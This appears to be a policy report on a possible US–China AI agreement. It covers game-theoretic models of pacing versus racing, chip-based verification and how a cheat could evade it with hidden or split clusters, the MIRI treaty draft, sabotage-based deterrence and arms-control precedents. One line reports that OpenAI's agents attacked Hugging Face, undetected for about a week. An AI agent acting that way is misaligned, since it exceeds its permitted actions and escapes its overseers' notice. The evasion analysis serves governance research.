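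An agreement on non-state actors would work better with fixed tests of what a model can do. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar, has proposed a list of models that companies may not publish, including any that could help users work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Washington and Beijing could adopt a common version of this list and each require its companies to withhold the weights of any model on it.

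China would give up more than the United States, since the leading American companies already keep their models closed. It would probably want something in return, such as access to defensive tools or looser chip controls. The benefit to China is also uncertain. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. But criminals can already do damage with less computing power. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

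### China's plans for world governance

Beijing wants agreements with Washington to exist alongside wider institutions that give developing countries a voice. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for human control of AI and help for developing countries. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, which was clearly aimed at US policy.

China added a global action plan at the 2025 World AI Conference, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). That autumn, Xi told leaders at the APEC summit that China still wanted to create a World AI Cooperation Organization to work on development strategies, rules and technical standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the organization, which has its headquarters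 in Shanghai.

Cheung and Wang compare the organisation with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to finance projects in developing countries. The new body mainly offers access to AI models, so it has more to do with spreading AI than with limiting it. Members that joined to obtain China's best models could be disappointed if Beijing agreed with Washington to withhold them.

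The United States is unlikely to accept the organisation as a place to set limits, because Trump opposes "globalist regulation". The two countries could still reach a bilateral deal. Cai says global AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers, but China could meet that demand by presenting a finished US–China text to other countries. A deal would be much harder if China insisted on negotiating the text in Shanghai or at the United Nations from the start.

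### Would Beijing bargain in good faith?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thinks cooperation will be necessary in the long term but doubts that China is willing to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. The best evidence for his view is China's secrecy. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai created a public list of software weaknesses that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

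Safety testing is often hidden too. The Bulgarian report cites an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of those models were probably too weak to need much testing, so the figure may overstate the problem. Trivium's podcast raises a more serious concern for the planned incident channel. It suggests, based on China's response to Covid, that Beijing would withhold information about a major AI incident.

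But secrecy doesn't prove bad faith. US federal law doesn't generally require companies to disclose such incidents either, and Google revealed Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper asked. A government that hides an accident from its public might still report it privately to a rival if silence could lead to a military crisis.

There is better evidence that China wants to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have all released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, even though some customers would have valued those abilities. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be capable enough in cyber and biology to do real harm. The companies may have acted mainly because of the draft export rules. If so, Beijing can change what its developers release even before a rule is final.

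The sceptics are probably right to doubt an agreement on pacing, but too pessimistic about narrower commitments. China has its own reasons to keep powerful models from hackers and terrorists, and to prevent an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack, so it could keep promises on those subjects without trusting Washington. It has given no comparable sign that it wants to slow its own laboratories.

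How China applies its export rules will be an early test of its motives. If officials refuse licences for models that fail safety tests and approve harmless ones, they are probably trying to reduce danger. If approvals slow down whenever Washington tightens chip controls, Beijing is using the rules as leverage. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the draft rules as showing that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

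Beijing would also show real interest in the incident channel if it reported a failure at a Chinese laboratory before journalists or foreign intelligence agencies found out, much more than if it only complained about American accidents. Its motives would be clearest if a Chinese company overtook the Americans in a dangerous field such as hacking. A government that wanted limits only to slow its rival would then have little use for them, so continued Chinese support would be strong evidence that it was really concerned about the risks.

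## Would both sides keep a pacing agreement, and could cheating be detected?

The United States and China would have good reason to keep a pacing agreement if each expected to catch the other cheating within a few months, or if both believed that racing could also ruin the country that raced. Satellites and chip records could probably expose a secret project that used tens of thousands of AI chips and made little effort to hide. But no known method reliably finds a thousand chips in an ordinary building, and developers need fewer chips every year to reach a given level of capability.

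### The race as a two-player game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why either side might cheat. Suppose each government can either pace its AI development or race. Four letters stand for what a government gets:

- T (temptation): it races while the other paces.
- R (reward): both pace.
- P (punishment): both race.
- S (sucker's payoff): it paces while the other races.

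Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the payoffs and risks in the examples below that use them. Each cell of the table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China paces, the United States gets 5 points by racing and 3 by pacing. If China races, the United States gets 1 point by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for the United States either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which AI companies also face.

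However, governments make this choice repeatedly, so each can punish the other later for cheating. Suppose one side cheats undetected for k periods, after which the deal collapses and both sides race permanently. Let δ (delta) be the weight a leader gives to a gain next period relative to the same gain now, so δ = 0.8 means next period's gain counts for 80 per cent as much.

A government that keeps the deal gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A government that cheats gets T for k periods and P from then on, worth [T(1−δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1−δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good when R ≥ T − δ^k(T−P), which rearranges to:

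δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other side notices cheating after one period (k = 1), pacing holds when δ is at least 0.5. If it takes three periods (k = 3), δ must be at least about 0.79, because 0.79 cubed is roughly 0.5. Leaders must therefore be much more patient for pacing to hold when detection is slow. A president near the end of his term, or a leader who expects the other side to abandon the deal anyway, may not be that patient.

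The formula also assumes that the cheat can still be punished once the other side finds out. If a period is three months, k = 3 means nine months of secret racing. Most estimates of the US lead fall between three months and a year, so in nine months China could overtake the United States, or the United States could get far out of reach. Ending the deal would then be a weak punishment.

### When racing endangers the racer

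Suppose racing carries a probability p of a catastrophe worth −10 to the racer. Racing against a pacing rival is then worth 5(1−p) − 10p, or 5 − 15p. At p = 0.1 this is 3.5, still better than the 3 from pacing, but it falls below 3 once p exceeds 2/15, or about 0.13. Above that level, each side does best by pacing if the other paces, so neither would gain by cheating even if nobody could detect it.

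A government's best response to a racing rival depends on who would suffer from a catastrophe and whether a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose that p = 0.2, that a catastrophe would hit both countries whoever caused it, and that two racers are no more dangerous than one. A government whose rival is racing then gets −1.2 by racing too and −2 by holding back, so it races. This game has two stable outcomes, one where both pace and one where both race. Game theorists call it a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each side wants to pace if it is confident that the other will, so inspections would help mainly by providing that confidence.

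If the second side to race adds a separate 20 per cent risk, racing when the other side also races is worth about −3. Each side then does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a game about whether to let AI improve itself. When the two players' risks add together, a low risk makes going ahead worthwhile, a moderate one produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a high one makes going ahead harmful even to the player who does it. When the risks don't add together, a high risk produces a stag hunt.

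*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that favour racing more strongly. In a single round, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The safe pair therefore expects more once the risk of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent. This matches the threshold above only by coincidence, but in both models a fairly modest risk can be enough to change the players' incentives.

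*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe lowers every player's payoff, so the harm cancels out. Players race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, and higher risk makes them race under a wider range of conditions.

That argument works if the rival is going to race anyway. In the example where two racers are no more dangerous than one, a government whose rival is racing faces a 20 per cent risk whether or not it races too, so it may as well try to win. But if the rival would pace, the government's own decision to race raises the risk from zero to 20 per cent. The disagreement is therefore about whether a government can expect its rival to hold back. Leaders can influence that expectation by talking directly, but they would find it hard to sustain without some way to check that the other side is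 pacing.

### What the simple model omits

The model gives both countries the same payoffs, although they start from different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds the size of the lead to a similar model, because the side that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the side that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. China could therefore be more tempted to cheat than the US, especially under a deal that preserved the US lead.

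The model also treats each country as one player, but private companies do most of the AI development. A company could break an American promise without Washington, or even its own managers, knowing. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If Washington relied on company reports, it could be honestly mistaken when it told Beijing that everyone was complying.

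Finally, the two governments may disagree about p. If the United States puts it at 5 per cent and China at 20 per cent, racing while the other side paces is worth 4.25 to the United States and 2 to China, so the United States would break the deal and China would keep it. Sharing evidence about dangerous models could therefore help an agreement as much as inspections do, if it brought the two estimates closer.

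### Ways to find a cheat

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement focus on chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and advocacy group, compares eight of these proposals. It divides the task into monitoring known chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

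| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | New chips from known factories, and large purchases | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | Partly, in export licences and sales records |
| Imagery and power data | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and the kind of work inside | Yes, though power records need a utility's help |
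| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are where their owner says | Undeclared sites, and work done between visits | Yes, for export checks |
| Records of computing work | False statements about a declared training run | Work on undeclared chips | Only as research |
| Devices in or beside chips | What a chip has been running | Chips without the device, or with one somebody has tampered with | Basic security features do, but not treaty-grade versions |
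| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Yes, in other fields |

**Chip counts.** New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Existing chips are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

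The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to trace chips. The US Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore company in 2024 over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Its agents made on-site checks with the Singaporean police, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), and the criminal inquiry was still open in November 2026. Investigating this one company had taken about two years, even with a friendly government's help. In the model above, such a delay would make k very large.

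The rule Washington issued that month makes overseas data centres identify their end users if they serve companies in China and some other countries. But it exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, as The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports. Alibaba, an online retailer, and ByteDance, a social media company, both build advanced models. To apply the exemption properly, someone must be able to tell what the chips are doing, which isn't possible just by counting them.

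Chips could also report their own location. The Trump administration recommended exploring this in July 2025, and members of both parties had introduced bills to require it. At the time nobody had settled how the technology would work or what it would cost, according to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). Senators were still considering chip-tracking proposals in November 2026.

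**Imagery and power data.** Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. A data centre with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks unusually large for the building. In a test, one automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

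Electricity records have similar limits because various kinds of site draw more than 10 megawatts. They include many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide, by an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that if a state worked to conceal its facilities, nobody could rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their 10,000-chip detection threshold for undisguised sites rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

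**On-site inspection.** *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a visit would work. The company first uploads its inventory. Inspectors then check the serial numbers in the building against the reported ones, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and file a list of discrepancies. Visits could be announced or unannounced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says inspections are feasible now but take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

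The political obstacles are greater than the technical ones. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. But Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory during training, as tech analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Allowing foreign inspectors would be a much larger step, and even the two governments' incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

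**Records of computing work.** A developer could log the code, data and saved stages of each training run. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and check that they got the same result. They could also compare the total declared work with an estimate, based on power meter readings, of how much the data centre could have done. A large shortfall would suggest that the developer had left some work out.

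In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) find that this approach has unsolved problems. A cheat might design data or code that passes a partial repeat. The inspectors would also need a small group of computers that both countries trusted, since neither would want to hand its rival a frontier model to check.

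**Devices in or beside chips.** A chip with suitable security features could keep a tamper-resistant record of what it had run. This could give inspectors more detail than any other method, but both governments would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and owners might have to replace older chips. A network tap would sit outside the chips and intercept the data passing between them. Engineers could fit some versions to existing equipment. Baker and colleagues expect both kinds of device to remain open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress.

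**Whistleblowers** could expose a secret project, because it needs staff and one of them might talk. Governments could quickly set up schemes to reward and protect whistleblowers, and could also interview researchers. Nobody knows how well this would work, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. It would probably work better in the United States than in China, where even ordinary AI incidents often stay secret. Even without these schemes, intelligence agencies would recruit informants in both countries.

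Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually use such methods to build six largely independent layers of checks, each able to verify compliance by itself when complete. But their work covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they say many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre. Until someone builds one, negotiators will have little evidence that the methods work together.

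### A treaty draft with compute limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has written the most complete draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Each would have a veto on its executive council, and a technical body would run the checks. The draft sorts training runs by the amount of compute they use:

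- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers can train freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must submit their code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which can only use methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10^23 FLOP is banned.

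The draft would also require owners to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility within 120 days. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals would own that many. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would monitor how the chips in declared facilities were used, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could monitor.

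Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to fit the training thresholds. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a little unapproved training but would find a banned run impractical. They admit that clusters this small would be hard to find. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100.

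The draft goes far beyond pacing. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about a hundred times as much computation as the draft would allow. Even the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been prohibited. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that a halt would give up the US lead and that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

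Other drafts set looser limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare MIRI's draft with Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table below converts some of these proposals' limits on computing speed into approximate numbers of H100s.

| Draft | Training banned above | Licensing or monitoring from | Smallest cluster under oversight |
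|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not stated | Not stated |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would allow a model the size of Astra under licence and leave room for runs ten times larger, so they are closer to pacing. But all three drafts that set a minimum cluster size put it well below the 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably find. Governments would have to find the smaller clusters through their own reporting laws and police, and each side would need some way to check that the other's police were really looking. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse how governments would do this, and it may be the hardest part.

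### Why compute limits weaken

A compute limit controls capability only indirectly, and it becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in four years, and 16 H100s could train it in nine days. A treaty that kept the same threshold would then allow almost anyone with $500,000 to train a model as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

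Improving algorithms also make cheating harder to detect. At the chip speed the MIRI draft assumes, about 13,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in three months. A real project would need more chips for experiments and failed attempts, so satellites could probably find its data center unless someone disguised it. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the equivalent run would need about 4,300 chips after one year and fewer than 1,500 after two, by which point the data center would look like an ordinary commercial building.

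Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. A similar discovery could make an agreed limit obsolete before the two governments could revise it.

Developers could also cheat by splitting a training run across many small sites. Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, so it usually takes place in one building or a few close together, but new methods need less communication. The MIRI draft tries to prevent such splitting by treating chips as one cluster if they work together or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second. However, inspectors can apply that definition only to chips they have found.

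For these reasons Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. Their draft would ban work on more efficient training methods, on training spread over many sites and on better AI chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research, few enough for governments to track and interview. Even so, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that monitoring known chips cannot stop researchers from developing and using new algorithms in small secret data centres, though it can limit the damage by keeping those algorithms out of the largest ones.

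Winning support for a research ban would also be much harder. An algorithm can fit in a few pages, and the same discovery can make both dangerous and useful models cheaper. The two governments could instead lower the compute limit every year. If they lowered it more slowly than algorithms improved, cheating would become easier, but if they kept up, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

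A stricter limit also makes cheating more tempting. The MIRI draft would cap legal training at 10^24 FLOP, so a secret run on 13,000 chips would produce by far the most heavily trained new model in the world. Under a looser pacing deal, legal projects would continue with far more computing power, and the same secret run might not catch up with them. The temptation to cheat (T) would be lower, so both countries would find the deal easier to keep. But legal development would remain faster and more dangerous than under a halt.

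AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a detailed scenario in which Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. They report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

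The 99 per cent figure is only partly reassuring, because the remaining one per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, many times what a secret run would need. A cheat would first have to gather enough of them from scattered owners, though. The claim that covert projects would lag behind open ones also depends on the open ones being allowed to move fairly quickly.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even perfect verification would not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds or who inspects sites linked to the military. He thinks Washington would find Plan A unacceptable because it would give Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up. If the plan instead preserved a decisive American advantage, he says, Beijing would see it as containment. In the terms of the model, inspections can shorten k, but the leaders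 would have to bargain to make R attractive to both sides.

### Sabotage as an alternative

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), proposes a form of deterrence that would not depend on a signed agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, for instance by corrupting a training run, and the threat of this would deter states from trying.

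A threat of sabotage would make cheating less attractive in the repeated game. If it reduced a cheat's payoff after discovery from 1 to −1 in each period, the right-hand side of the formula would fall from 2/4 to 2/6. With a three-period delay, leaders would then need a δ of only about 0.69, instead of 0.79. But the threat would not shorten the delay.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) mainly argues that states would need to see how close a rival was to superintelligence, and that doing so reliably is harder than the proposal assumes. Deterrence would fail if they missed a dangerous project, and they might attack without cause if they mistook a harmless one for a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence has an advantage because missiles and test explosions are easier to see than an improvement in software.

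*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other requirements for such a system. Each state would have to announce clear red lines that others could monitor, and be able and willing to carry out its threat. Security at AI companies would have to keep models from criminals but still let a rival government spy on the companies and sabotage them. This last requirement conflicts with efforts to make the laboratories more secure. Anthropic's work to protect its model weights, for example, could also keep out a foreign government.

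*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to an unrestricted race, but warns that if companies became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike on a data centre, which it calls dangerously unstable. It also expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that *Superintelligence Strategy* is wrong even in theory because it does not produce a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

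Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's AI project endangered their survival. They argue that stabilising measures could turn these threats into a workable system of deterrence. Their premise is plausible, since even the MIRI draft allows its members to disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions fail.

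A pacing agreement needs much the same measures that would make deterrence stable, such as agreed red lines and a reliable view of the other side's projects. Under an agreement, Washington could ask to inspect a suspicious building in China before deciding what to do about it, rather than relying only on satellite images and spies.

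## What do earlier leader-led agreements between rival powers show?

Rival leaders have made agreements that lasted for decades, mostly about accidents or about weapons each side could see. The leaders helped most when officials had already prepared a text and needed a political decision to finish it. None of the five cases below slowed a technology that private companies were building for profit. They are therefore much better evidence that leaders could agree on an AI incident channel than that they could agree to pace AI.

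| Agreement | What the leaders supplied | What officials had prepared | How each side checked the other | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Urgency, after the Cuban crisis | An earlier American proposal and a technical annex | Hourly test messages | Over 50 years |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | A summit at which to sign | Two rounds of talks between naval delegations | Ships' own observations and a yearly review | It outlived the Soviet Union |
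| Reykjavik, 1986, and the INF Treaty, 1987 | Deep cuts, and later the decision to drop a condition | Six years of interrupted talks | Inspections at bases and factories | 31 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nixon's decision to give up American biological weapons | A British draft and talks in Geneva | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Promise on commercial cyber theft, 2015 | A public promise by both presidents | Four days of talks under threat of sanctions | Victims and security companies looked for intrusions | About two years, by the American account |

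### Rules for avoiding accidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. At disarmament talks in Geneva, American negotiators had already proposed a faster link. The Soviets accepted the idea in April 1963, and the two governments signed a memorandum in June. Officials wrote its annex, which specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the teleprinters each side would supply.

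The hotline carried text, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to check their work. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so that each side would soon know if the line failed. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes how the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election.

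The sea agreement came after American and Soviet warships had spent the 1960s harassing each other. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker scraped against Soviet ships on two consecutive days. Naval delegations negotiated the rules in Moscow and Washington. The US navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed them in May 1972, while Richard Nixon was in Moscow for a summit with Leonid Brezhnev. Among other things, the rules forbid captains to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships.

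Nobody needed inspectors, because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. These meetings kept complaints among naval professionals and continued through the tense early 1980s.

Both agreements regulate behaviour without changing either side's forces. War on the Rocks calls such arrangements confidence-building measures and warns that they are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this kind. But a country that suddenly stops an established practice also gives its rivals an early warning.

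Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that governance often follows when people perceive an extreme risk. The hotline fits that pattern, but the sea agreement fits it less well because the collisions did only minor damage. The US and Chinese governments may therefore be able to agree on how to handle AI incidents before a disaster, if accidents happen often enough to bother them both.

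### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. They discussed halving their long-range nuclear forces and abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed over Reagan's planned missile defence system. Gorbachev wanted to confine its development to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

The meeting narrowed the dispute over intermediate-range missiles (those with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres), though it looked like a failure. The two leaders agreed to remove the longer-range ones from Europe, and Gorbachev accepted the principle of inspections on Soviet soil. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that a deal on these missiles also cover missile defence. The leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December.

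Gorbachev had to make the concession himself, because it gave up his main source of pressure on Reagan's favourite project. But the leaders could finish within a year because their officials had been negotiating over the same missiles since 1981, with one long break. Even at Reykjavik, experts worked through the night on the details. The proposals that went furthest beyond the experts' work, such as abolishing all ballistic missiles, alarmed American military chiefs and US allies and were never adopted.

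The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors counted missiles at bases, watched their destruction and could return at short notice. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's, so American inspectors had to check large shipments leaving the gate.

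The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia also had new reasons to want such missiles, so the end of inspections doesn't fully explain the treaty's collapse. Still, the treaty worked best while inspections continued.

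### A ban without inspections

Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. Britain had already proposed a ban, and negotiators in Geneva turned its proposal into the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. The convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

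The Soviet Union, one of the three governments looking after the treaty, enlarged its weapons programme soon after signing, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

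Kritski and Almeida cite the convention as a case where scientific concern and international cooperation established a global norm. Very few governments now defend biological weapons, but for about two decades the norm did not stop one of the treaty's most important members from building them. Of the five agreements, only the convention was meant to stop laboratory development of a technology, as a strict AI pacing deal would be.

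War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* explains part of the difficulty by comparing missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Inspectors who searched a factory for weapons could also learn its commercial secrets. Later negotiations on inspections failed partly over those secrets, biodefence and export controls.

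### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. "I indicated it has to stop", Obama told reporters, according to *US and China agree to stop cyber-theft for profit* (2015). The two leaders did not promise to stop ordinary spying.

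Washington had been pressing Beijing for more than a year. The Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against hackers. Shortly before Xi's visit, newspapers reported that the administration might use them against Chinese companies. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019), a memo from Congress's research service, says these reports appear to have prompted Beijing to send a high-level delegation for four days of talks. Some analysts thought Xi would have cancelled his trip if the sanctions had come first, so imposing them before the summit was a risk for Washington too.

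The 2015 US-China agreement on cybercrime was more specific than the 2026 announcement on AI incidents. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) lists the ministries and agencies that would take part in a dialogue on cybercrime. They would meet before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, and would set up a hotline for disputes about requests for help.

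In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye then tried to measure whether Chinese hacking had fallen. It counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups it believed were based in China or working for its interests. The number of intrusions active in a single month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

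FireEye gave the agreement little credit for the decline, which had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents spoke. It attributed the decline to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hackers and US pressure. In FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), a FireEye manager said the military reorganisation might have caused an "administrative lull". If so, some of the decline came from hackers waiting for new orders rather than from the agreement.

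But the decline also sped up. Between April 2014 and July 2015 the count fell by about two a month, a rate that would still have left it at about 20 in May 2016. The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, just before the summit, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. FireEye suspected that Beijing might have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. That would explain a short pause, but the count was still very low eight months after the visit.

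FireEye's figures came mainly from its customers' networks and mixed ordinary espionage with commercial theft. Victims often take months to notice an intrusion, so the most recent figures were probably too low. The threat of sanctions and the approaching summit probably sped up a decline that had already begun, and the agreement may have helped to prolong it.

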